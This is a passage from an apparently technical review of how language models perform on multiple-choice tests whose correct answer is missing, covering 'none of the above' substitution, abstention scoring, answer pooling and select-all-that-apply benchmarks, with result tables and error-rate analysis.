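| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2% | 10.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong on only 4.5% of the benchmark's ordinary items, which had no "none of the above" option. When that option was added, it rejected the right answer 18% of the time. A test in which "none of the above" is always correct would have shown only its low false-answer rate. Gemini 3.6 Flash has half the false-answer rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but a much higher false-abstention rate, so part of the difference between them is how readily they choose "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash has lower rates of both errors than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which a change in how readily it chooses "none" could not produce on its own.

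### How errors compound

Some of the drop would occur even in a solver that judges every option carefully. Suppose that it wrongly accepts each wrong option with probability *a*, independently of the others. It rejects all *k* wrong options with probability

P(all rejected) = (1 − a)ᵏ

If *a* is 0.05, the solver rejects each wrong option 95% of the time. It rejects all three wrong options of a four-option item with probability 0.95³ = 0.86, and all nine wrong options of a ten-option item with probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63. To reject all nine 95% of the time, it would need an *a* of about 0.006.

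On an ordinary item, the same mistakes often don't affect the score. A solver that rates both 29 and 33 as plausible still earns the point if it rates 29 higher. When "none of the above" replaces 29, the solver loses the point if it accepts 33.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. One misunderstanding can make several wrong options look right, which concentrates the errors on fewer items. In the extreme case, where the solver accepts either all of the wrong options or none of them, it rejects the whole list with probability 1 − *a*, or 0.95, however long the list is. At the other extreme, where it never accepts more than one wrong option per item, the probability is 1 − *ka*, which is 0.85 for three wrong options and 0.55 for nine. Differences in difficulty also make errors overlap. If *a* is 0 on half of the items and 0.10 on the other half, it still averages 0.05, but the solver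 rejects all nine wrong options on 69% of items instead of 63%.

Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, asked models about short stories in which people move objects around, with "Something else" as the last option. When that was the right answer, GPT-4o chose it 83.7% of the time with four wrong options and 76.0% with ten. If each wrong option had the same, independent chance of misleading the model, the rate with ten would be roughly 0.837^(10/4), or 64%.

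One explanation is that GPT-4o worked out its own answer before comparing it with the list. A solver that does this would go wrong mainly in working out the answer, no matter how many options there are. The small losses in mathematics fit this explanation, since those questions are the easiest to answer without looking at the options.

### Does a drop show pattern matching?

Two of the 2025 studies conclude from the drop that models rely on memory or familiar patterns. Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning behind a question is the same in both versions, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that the right option normally shares words and concepts with the question, and a model can pick it because it has seen them together. "None of the other answers" has no such connection, so to choose it, a model has to understand the subject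 well enough to reject the other options.

The results give this view some support. Models trained to reason lost less accuracy than most others in both studies. The average drop was also larger on MMLU, which is public and has probably appeared in training data, than on the private exam questions.

But the private questions also count against the simplest version of the claim, because the models lost half of their accuracy on them and can hardly have memorized unpublished questions. Memorization could explain at most the difference between the 50% and 57% drops, and the two exams differ in other ways too. The abstract of *None of the Others* also mentions larger drops on questions in their original language than on translations, as memorization would predict, but the averages in the paper show slightly smaller drops in the original language. On MMLU, the drop was 56.9% in the original English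 and 58.4% in the Spanish translation. On the private questions, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in the English translation.

Defenders of the claim can reply that a model may recall associations between concepts without having seen the question itself. This version of the claim is harder to test, but the results by subject make it difficult to apply to a model as a whole. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report these results on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. On the private questions in English, o3-mini scored 0.98 in mathematics both before and after the substitution, while in literature it fell from 0.65 to 0.05. If the drop measured whether a model reasons, o3-mini would be reasoning in mathematics and matching patterns in literature. That may be true, but the drop could have other explanations, including the compounding of errors.

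#### A runner-up becomes defensible

Many items ask for the best answer, and deleting it can leave a second-best answer that is good enough. One MMLU question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus, and the correct answer is "fetus". Tam and colleagues point out that once "fetus" is gone, a model has good reason to choose "embryo", the stage just before. With "none of the above" as the new key, that choice would be scored as a failure to reject the remaining options.

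Elhady and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of MMLU, classed 17.3% of the questions as best-answer items, and left such items unchanged in their own test. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed only questions whose options already included phrases like "none of the above" or "all of the above", and so kept about 95% of MMLU. If 17.3% of the questions they kept had a defensible second-best answer, a perfect solver could lose up to 17 points on those questions. That is more than the 12 points DeepSeek-R1 lost on MMLU in English, but much less than the 46 points Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost.

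The filters in the other studies are also imperfect. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to select questions, and its choices agreed with human judgements on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. But accuracy also fell sharply on the 68 medical questions that a clinician had approved, so faulty answer keys probably don't explain the whole drop.

#### The model reasons correctly but does not choose "none"

Song and colleagues tested this directly by hand-grading the written reasoning separately from the final choice. They used 300 school-level arithmetic problems and made "Something else" the right option in each.

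| Model | Correct reasoning | Chose "Something else" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo solved four in five of the problems but then usually chose a wrong number from the options. Models often picked the number closest to their own result, or repeated the calculation to try to reach one of the listed numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo can do the arithmetic, but someone who saw only its final choices would conclude that it can't. Part of the problem was the wording of the last option. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 32.3% of the time when it read "None of the above", almost twice as often as when it read "Something else".

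The none option can also make a model's reasoning look better than it is. GPT-4o chose "Something else" more often than it reasoned correctly, because a wrong result that matches no listed number still leads to the right choice. On the short stories, it chose "Something else" 83.7% of the time but reasoned correctly only 41.8% of the time. A score on such items, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reasons.

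The position of the none option may also cause confusion. Du and colleagues put "none of the above" in the place of the deleted option, so when that was the first option, the phrase had nothing above it. "None of the other answers" avoids this problem.

#### The none option is rarely the key

Exam writers often include "none of the above" as filler, so a model may learn from its training data that this option is usually wrong. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason why several models did worse than chance. A model that failed to detect that the right answer was missing and guessed at random would choose "none of the above" about a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it only 9% of the time on MMLU in English, so the model must have been biased against that option.

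Tam and colleagues tried to train this habit away. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B on MMLU practice questions, some with a none option that was right and some with one that was wrong. The most successful method showed the model pairs of right and wrong replies. Compared with a copy trained only on ordinary questions, the resulting model was more accurate when "none" was right (57.7% against 28.5%) but less accurate when "none" was wrong (54.7% against 64.1%). The copy trained on ordinary questions did better in the second case because it avoided "none", which in effect left it with three options instead of four. The training made the model choose "none" more readily, but it also improved the model's judgement, because average accuracy over both kinds of question rose from 46.3% to 56.2%.

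Avoiding "none of the above" because it is usually wrong is still a kind of pattern matching. But the pattern is in how people write exams, so a model's use of it doesn't show whether the model understands medicine or history, which the two studies set out to measure.

The habit is weaker in recent models. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about photographs, includes a task in which "none of the above" is the correct answer for 14.2% of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose it 14.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 18.6%, while the three weakest open models chose it far more often than it was correct. A model can still choose it at the right rate but on the wrong items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered only 34.6% of the whole benchmark correctly.

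#### People also do worse

People also find these items harder. In an experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014), which Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The students lost about a third of their original score, while the 28 models lost about half of theirs. Other research that Elhady and colleagues review suggests that a "none of the above" option can lower students' confidence and lead them to avoid that option even when it is right. Similarly, Wells (1993) found that eyewitnesses are prone to identify someone when the right response is to identify nobody.

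Students can also earn undeserved credit, as GPT-4o did on the short stories. A student who knows that the listed options are wrong can choose "none of the above" without knowing the right answer. But the format doesn't seem to make exams less reliable. Rich and Johanson (1990) measured reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect, and found 0.865 for items with a none option and 0.828 for items without one.

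The students' scores dropped too, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a test-taker doesn't reason. The models lost a larger share, which could mean that they rely more on familiar patterns, but the students and the models answered different questions. None of the five substitution studies gave its modified items to people. A doctor who took both versions of the 68 medical questions might also do worse on the modified ones, and until someone measures that loss, there is no human baseline for the 9 to 38 points that the models lost.

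## Removing the right answer and allowing the model to abstain

A model can choose a printed "none of the above" as it would any other option. A stricter test deletes the right option without replacing it. With 29 deleted, the prime-number question lists only 21, 27 and 33, and the model has to reject the whole list, either in its own words or with a reply the instructions permit, such as "abstain".

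Scores on such items reflect the ability to reject a list with no correct answer, but they also depend on what the model knows, how readily it declines questions in general, and how the test lets it decline. Three benchmarks from 2026 each control for one of these other influences.

### Least incorrect options and obedient replies

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used true-or-false checks to show that models accept many wrong options. They proposed that a model picks the option it finds least incorrect without treating it as the only correct one. They took items that a model had solved under every ordering of the options and replaced the right option with meaningless characters. The prompt allowed the reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of the items and GPT-4o mini on about 33%. On most of the other items, the models chose an option they had never chosen when the right one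 was present.

The models' mistakes fit the same explanation. When GPT-4o got an MMLU item wrong, the researchers asked it to name every option that could be correct. It included the right option 89.9% of the time and its original wrong choice 90.8% of the time. GPT-4o had often accepted both options but ranked the wrong one higher.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and told them to reply only with A or B. A model earned credit if it pointed out the problem or gave the true sum anyway. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every sum correctly when one of the two options was right. When both were wrong, GPT-4o never earned credit and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 0.1% of the time. A warning that the answer might not be among the options raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate to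 99% but GPT-4o's to only 0.9%.

Neither model had trouble with the arithmetic. The instruction to reply with A or B didn't allow a model to reject both, so it could comply only by giving a wrong answer. In another version, Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns like "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, which looks more like following the instruction than believing the answer was correct. Llama 3.1 405B refused every time.

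People have some of the same tendency. *When All Options Are Wrong* (Góral and Wiśnios, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports a quiz of 30 sums given to 50 people. Three of the sums had no right option. Participants were told to choose from the options, but they typed their replies and could object. They averaged 26.5 out of 27 on the ordinary sums and reportedly spotted an average of 2.02 of the three faulty ones. The true average may be slightly lower, because the paper also reports that 14 people spotted none and 15 missed exactly one, which would make it at most 1.86. Either way, a sizeable minority accepted a faulty question despite being able to do the sums.

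### Testing only what the model can solve

Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* lets models abstain and examines their replies to questions that they can answer. It uses mathematics items from MMLU-Pro with ten options each. Every model first answered the original items three times. Kim and Jung then deleted the right option and allowed the reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt gave 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and included the instruction "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

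The main results cover only the items that a model had answered correctly in all three original runs, a restriction that Kim and Jung call *correct-conditioned analysis*. Someone guessing at random among ten options would pass this filter once in 1,000 items. The filter is weaker against a model that repeats the same lucky guess, but it removes most items on which the model was only guessing.

| Model | Accuracy on original items | Wrong choices after removal, solved items only |
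|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

Not knowing the right answer explains little of the failure. GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time on items it had reliably solved, and only slightly more often, 11.6%, on all items. Each model has its own set of solved items, which makes comparisons between models less exact. But GPT-5 solved 1,080 of the 1,118 items and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 1,051, so both solved at least 1,013 of the same items, and differences in the items can't account for most of the gap between the two models.

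Faulty items can also make a model appear to fail. One item asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and marks "1:04" as correct, but the options also include "15:60", which is the same ratio. A model that chooses "15:60" after "1:04" is deleted is therefore right. Kim and Jung used ChatGPT and Gemini to look for such cases, reviewed them by hand and excluded 119 of 1,237 items. Before this filtering, the failure rates on solved items were 13.5% for GPT-5 and 23.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, so ambiguous or mislabelled items had accounted for a few percentage points.

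If errors on the nine options were independent, GPT-5 would fail on 10.2% of items by accepting each wrong option only 1.2% of the time. But in two replies, GPT-5 mini works out the right answer and then chooses something else, which is a different kind of failure.

In one question, GPT-5 mini had to sum the series 1/eⁿ + 1/(n(n+1)) over all positive integers n. It correctly found 1 + 1/(e − 1), or about 1.58198, and chose 1.581 from the original options. When that option was removed, it repeated the calculation, wrote that 1.618 was the closest option and chose it. This is partly a flaw in the question, because the official answer is itself inexact, so a solver already had to accept a near match.

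The other question asks how many vertices a graph needs before it must contain either three vertices that are all connected to each other or two that are not connected. The answer is 3, and GPT-5 mini found it both times. When 3 was missing from the list, the model took this as evidence of a misprint in the question and concluded that the intended answer must be 6, which is correct if the question asks for *three* unconnected vertices.

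On 340 MMLU items from several subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of those it had previously solved when the right answer was removed, though only three options remained. Kim and Jung warn against comparing this result directly with the one for the mathematics items because the two sets differ in many ways.

The wording of the permission to abstain greatly affected how often models chose a wrong option. The table shows this rate on solved items under three instructions, with the points unchanged.

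| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling models to abstain when unsure helped some and slightly hurt others. This makes sense because a model that has calculated 1.582 and doesn't find it among the options isn't unsure of anything. Only the instruction about missing answers applies to its situation.

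Changing the penalty for a wrong choice had almost no effect. No model's rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points as the penalty rose from half a point to 2 points.

### When guessing pays

The scoring rule in this test sometimes rewards a guess. Suppose a solver gives its favourite option a probability *p* of being right. Choosing it has an expected score of

4p − 1(1 − p) = 5p − 1

Abstaining scores 0, so choosing pays whenever *p* is above 1/5, or 20%. In general, with a reward *r* for a right answer and a penalty *λ* for a wrong one, the threshold is

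p > λ / (r + λ)

With a reward of 4, the threshold is 11% for a penalty of half a point and 33% for a penalty of 2 points.

A solver with no idea which option is right gains nothing by guessing at the usual penalty of 1 point. Even if one of the nine options had to be right, a blind guess would succeed 11% of the time and lose 4/9 of a point on average. Guessing improves the expected score only if the solver has some reason to favour one option. If it saw a 25% chance that the graph question contained a misprint and that 6 was the intended answer, choosing 6 would gain a quarter of a point on average. The prompt makes a misprint seem more plausible, since it offers 4 points for a correct answer that is never on the list. Kim and Jung kept that reward to avoid revealing that the answer was missing.

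A wrong choice may therefore be a reasonable result of assuming that the list must contain the intended answer, which is nearly always true on ordinary tests but false here. But the prompt also included an instruction for when none of the choices was correct. A model that has worked out that the answer is 3, found that 3 is missing and still chosen 6 has disregarded that instruction, even if its guess has a positive expected score.

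Raising the penalty had little effect on the choices, so deliberate gambling is unlikely to explain most of them. A model that compared its probability of being right with the threshold would guess less often as the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, unless that probability almost never fell in that range.

Questions that do have answers provide more direct evidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0.1 to 100, and asked the models how confident they were. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 91% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 mini reported an average confidence of 67.0% when the penalty was 10 or more, yet it kept answering. Judged by its stated confidence, its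 decisions were rational on only 25.6% of the questions, though the confidence a model states may differ from whatever guides its decisions.

Confidence can still influence abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a model's probability of abstaining as a function of its confidence and the question's difficulty, and estimates the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. A model could apply such a threshold consistently while ignoring the threshold implied by the penalty in its prompt, so the two findings are compatible.

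*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effects of wording and stakes on short factual questions. It tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, although it should have risen.

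Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. These models are much weaker than GPT-5, and larger models responded more to thresholds in other experiments Moon reviews. But the study shows that a prompt can make models abstain often without weighing the risks.

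This also matters for the results on solved items. Kim and Jung allowed "ABSTAIN" only after deleting the right option, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly on that part of the test.

### Sensitivity and reluctance

To find out whether a model abstains *because* the answer is missing, an evaluator has to offer the same chance to abstain when the answer is present. *Sensitivity* is the difference between the two abstention rates:

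sensitivity = P(abstain | answer absent) − P(abstain | answer present)

Sensitivity also equals 1 minus the false-answer rate minus the false-abstention rate. A model that abstains at random on 90% of all items has a sensitivity of 0, as does a model that never abstains. A perfect solver has a sensitivity of 1, or 100 percentage points. The abstention rate when the answer is present measures the model's *reluctance* to answer.

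ArcticAbstain, the benchmark that Wilcox and colleagues built from Arctic research papers, contains two versions of each of its 194 questions. One version has the right option and three wrong ones, and the other has four wrong ones. Both also include the option "I abstain from answering". Eight models answered each version three times at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer absent | Difference in points |
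|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Reluctance ranged from 0% to 63%, while removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on half of the items when the right answer was removed, but almost as often when it was there. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on a tenth of the items with the right answer removed. A test with only those items would therefore have overstated the difference in the two models' ability to reject a bad list. Only the increases in abstention for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 remained statistically significant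 after a correction for testing eight models.

A difference in percentage points has a drawback of its own. A model that hardly ever abstains has little room to show one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people notice a signal from how readily they report one, offers an alternative. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies it to models that carry out tasks, some of which they should decline:

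d′ = z(abstention rate when abstaining is right) − z(abstention rate when acting is right)

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures discrimination, and the criterion measures how strongly the model tends to act. For the Arctic results, d′ is about 0.31 for ChatGPT Astra and 0.26 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their discrimination is nearly the same, so most of the gap between 11.1 and 3.9 points reflects how readily they abstain. Both values are low compared with those in *AgentAbstain*, where models ranged from 0.99 to 2.06, though on very different tasks.

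Low sensitivity may come from a lack of knowledge as well as poor judgement, because Wilcox and colleagues did not restrict the test to questions that a model could solve. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained, and the published totals imply that it chose the right option only about 57% of the time when that option was present. On many of the other questions, it probably could not have noticed that the right answer had been removed.

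ChatGPT Astra's results allow a rough correction for this. With the right option present, it answered 37.0% of the time, and the totals imply that about 92% of those answers were right. With the right option removed, it still answered 25.9% of the time. If removing the right option never led it to answer an item it would otherwise have abstained on, it chose a wrong option on about 70% of the items it answered when the right option was present. That is far above GPT-5's 10.2% in mathematics, but the estimate rests on averages, and a proper check would compare the model's responses to each item with and without the right option.

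Errors in the questions could also reduce the measured sensitivity. Language models wrote them and checked every option against the source paper, but no Arctic scientist reviewed them. If one of the four supposedly wrong options was acceptable, choosing it was reasonable. Astra's high accuracy on the questions it answered suggests that the answer key is usually right for those, but it gives little evidence about the rest.

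#### Two meanings of "I abstain"

"I abstain" can mean that no option fits or that the model doesn't know which is right, so a careful model that doesn't know the answer should abstain on both versions of an item. This adds nothing to its sensitivity. The scoring counts ChatGPT Astra's 63% as false abstention, but the model's accuracy when it did answer suggests that it often declined questions it would have got wrong.

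*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that judging whether an answer is wrong and judging whether a question has an answer require different internal signals. It sorts replies to a set of questions into right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to questions that have none. Many abstention methods estimate how uncertain the model's answer is and decline to answer when the uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. This can help identify wrong answers, but it doesn't reliably identify questions that have no answer. For example, a model that confidently calculates 1.582 has no reason to doubt its result, but it should still reject a list of options that doesn't include 1.582.

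Offering models an option to abstain can itself make them reluctant to answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models abstained on 34.5% of answerable items and on 85.1% of items for which "Unknown" was the correct label. The 50.6-point difference shows that they could often distinguish the two, far better than the models in ArcticAbstain could, although the tasks were different.

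### Pooling the options of several questions

Eltahir and colleagues change the format with a method called *answer pooling*. They put the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to match each question with its answer. The model may use each option only once.

Suppose an ordinary multiple-choice question asks when the Oslo flight leaves and offers 08:10, 02:15, 03:40 and 04:05. Someone who remembers only that the airport is closed at night can rule out the last three. A second question asks about the Rome flight and includes the correct answer, 17:45, among its options. If the two sets of options are combined into one list, 17:45 becomes a plausible answer to the Oslo question, and knowing the opening hours is no longer enough to answer it.

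Pooling also makes blind guessing much less likely to succeed. If the list has *M* different options and the group has *N* questions, the chance of guessing the whole group right is

(M − N)! / M!

The method's *guessing floor* is the chance of getting every answer right by guessing. For the two flight questions, with eight options, it is 1/8 × 1/7, or 1 in 56, compared with 1 in 16 for two separate items. For five questions with four options each, combining them lowers it from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,860,480.

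A model that recognizes the right answer should do equally well in both formats, provided no other option in the pool also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore treat any loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the model had gained by ruling out weak options, and call it the *elimination credit*. On QuALITY, the test of long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, a credit of 3.2 points, while the weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, a credit of 23.7 points.

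The drop in accuracy could instead come from the length of the list or the work of matching. To check, the researchers kept the list at the same length but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer to a question about some other passage. Five models averaged 84.2% on these lists, compared with 75.8% on ordinary items and 59.6% on pooled ones. The models can evidently handle long lists when the wrong options are irrelevant. But irrelevant options are easy to rule out, so the gain might hide a small drop in accuracy caused by the format.

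Some of the credit may also reflect ambiguity. At least two of three screening models found another acceptable answer in the pool for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. That is more than the 3.2 points Gemini 3.8 Flash lost, so its small credit is hard to interpret. But ambiguity at that rate can't explain a loss of 23.7 points.

#### The same missing answers in three formats

Pooling makes it easy to create questions without a valid option. Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five right answers from each group and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. They also removed the same answers from ordinary items. One version of these items listed "none" as an option, and the other only included an instruction that allowed the reply "none". The table gives the false-answer rates.

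| Model | Ordinary item, printed none option | Ordinary item, instruction only | Pooled, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 30.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7% | 49.7% | 67.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.0% | 57.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2% | 77.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

Printing "none" as an option can matter a lot. Qwen3-8B answered 45.7% of the questions that had no valid answer when "none" was printed and 97.5% when it had to write the word itself, although the instructions in both versions explained what to do if the answer was missing.

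Some random guesses also land on a printed "none" option. Printing it raised the false-abstention rate of ten of the eleven models compared with pooling, so part of the improvement comes from models saying "none" more readily. Sensitivity takes this into account, and it still differs widely. For Qwen3-8B, it is 35 points with the printed option and about 0 in the pool, where the model almost never wrote "none" for any question. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it is 72 points with the printed option and 63 in the pool. Each model's false-answer rate therefore needs to be reported with the format that produced it.

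Accuracy does not reliably predict the false-answer rate. On the pooled questions that kept their right answer, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 75.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 75.3%, but their false-answer rates were 27.8% and 69.8%. The rate also varies by subject. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the pooled rate was 16.7% on QuALITY and 37.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

All the pooling experiments ran with reasoning switched off where possible and at the lowest effort otherwise, so they probably overstate how often the same models would fail in normal use. When Kim and Jung told models to reply without any explanation, the rate of wrong choices on solved items rose from 13.6% to 69.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 27.6% to 58.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. It hardly changed for GPT-5 mini (12.8% and 13.4%), because that model can reason before it writes its reply. More reasoning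 does not always prevent these failures, however, since the models in ArcticAbstain ran at high effort and still reacted little when the right answer was removed.

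## Selecting every correct option from a list

A model that can reject a list with no right option may still have trouble with a list that has several. In the *select all that apply* format, it has to return every right option and no wrong ones. It doesn't have to think of the answers itself, because they are all on the list. For example, the question "Which of these numbers are prime?" with the options 21, 29, 31, 33 and 37 has the answer set {29, 31, 37}. A reply can go wrong in three ways:

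| Reply | Error |
|---|---|
| 29, 31 | Too few options |
| 29, 31, 33, 37 | Too many options |
| 29, 31, 33 | The right number, but the wrong ones |

Exact-match scoring gives all three replies a score of 0. A solver who replies "29, 31" may believe that 37 is composite, or may have stopped before reaching it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a solver judges each of the five numbers correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It returns exactly the right set with probability

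0.9⁵ = 0.59

With ten options the probability falls to 35%, and with fifteen to 21%. For the five numbers above, three of them prime, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right set | 59.0% |
| Too few options | 22.5% |
| Too many options | 14.1% |
| The right number, but the wrong ones | 4.4% |

This solver has no tendency to stop early. It selects too few options more often than too many only because there are three primes it can miss but only two composites it can wrongly accept. Almost nine in ten of its failures have the wrong number of options, so a model selecting the wrong number is weak evidence that it has a separate problem working out how many answers there are.

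### SATA-BENCH and count bias

Xu and colleagues built the 1,604 questions in SATA-BENCH from six existing collections, which cover reading comprehension, toxic language, news, biomedicine, European law and events in biotechnology. Several of these collections label each text with its topics. The researchers used those labels as the correct options and drew the wrong options at random from the remaining labels. Each question has between 3 and 15 options, of which an average of 3.55 are correct.

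The researchers removed vague, unreadable and near-duplicate questions, and asked five people whether each remaining question was clear. At least two annotators then checked every answer key, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators could see anonymous answers from four models, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 3, which the benchmark later tested. This may have biased some keys towards those models' answers.

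The study tested 27 models, none released after April 2025, and told them that every question had at least two right answers. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact match rate, at 41.8%. The last column of the table shows how many more or fewer options each model selected, on average, than the number of right answers.

| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Right number of options | Average difference |
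|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 46.1% | −0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 45.5% | −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.9% | 80.3% | 85.1% | 42.6% | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | 22.1% | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.3% | 87.8% | 38.8% | 11.9% | −2.24 |

Paid volunteers without expert knowledge got 17.9% of the sets exactly right, so the questions are also hard for people.

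Xu and colleagues call the tendency to select the wrong number of options *count bias*. They measure it by the average difference between the number of options selected and the number that are correct, by the average size of that difference regardless of direction, and by how often the two numbers match. The average difference can mislead on its own, because selecting too many options on some questions offsets selecting too few on others. For GPT-4.1 it was almost zero, but the model was off by an average of 0.85 options per question.

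When o3 selected the right number of options, it had the right set 91% of the time, so most of its failures had the wrong number. The same would be true of a solver that made independent errors on each option, so the direction of the errors is better evidence of bias. SATA-BENCH has more wrong options than right ones, so a solver equally likely to misjudge either kind would select too many, but most of the models selected too few. The shortfall was largest where questions had many correct options. In biomedicine, where 5.67 options are correct on average, models selected 1.71 too few, compared with 0.09 too few in news, where 2.36 are correct.

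Telling three of the models how many options were right raised exact match by about 21 points. Telling them only the average for the whole benchmark, a general hint to select more options, lowered it by 5.7 points. In another version, the researchers split each question into single-answer questions. A question with three right and six wrong options, for example, became three questions, each with one of the right options and all six wrong ones. The models solved every part for 45.5% of the original questions. On more than half of the questions, they chose a wrong option over a right one at least once, and knowing the number of answers would not fix this.

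### Selection bias

A model may also favour or avoid certain option letters whatever they stand for, which is called *selection bias*. One measure is the standard deviation of recall across the letters. It is 6.8 points for o3 and 17.4 for DeepSeek R1. Xu and colleagues add a measure of their own, selection probability divergence:

SPD = Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ/pᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here *pᵢ* is how often letter *i* is right and *qᵢ* is how often the model selects it. A letter adds nothing if *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are equal. If a letter is right on 40% of questions and the model selects it on 20%, it adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35. This amount grows without limit as *qᵢ* approaches zero.

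This measure doesn't cleanly separate selection bias from count bias. A model that selected all 15 letters half as often as it should wouldn't favour any letter, but it would still score 5.2. Most of the large models score below 1. Qwen2.5-14B scores 21.0, and part of that must come from selecting too few options overall.

### Scores from 2026

Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind but no better on others. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,703 questions about microscope images. Exact match ranged from 43.2% to 83.2%, with Qwen3.5-Plus first and Claude Opus 4.7 second at 79.3%. But a language model wrote the questions and answers, and they may be easier than those in SATA-BENCH. In *MMDM* (November 2026), a benchmark of decision-making tasks, the best exact match on a shared set of 523 questions was 36.9%. The models did best at choosing suitable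 tools for a job, where each option can be judged separately, and much worse when the options depended on each other, as the steps of a plan do.

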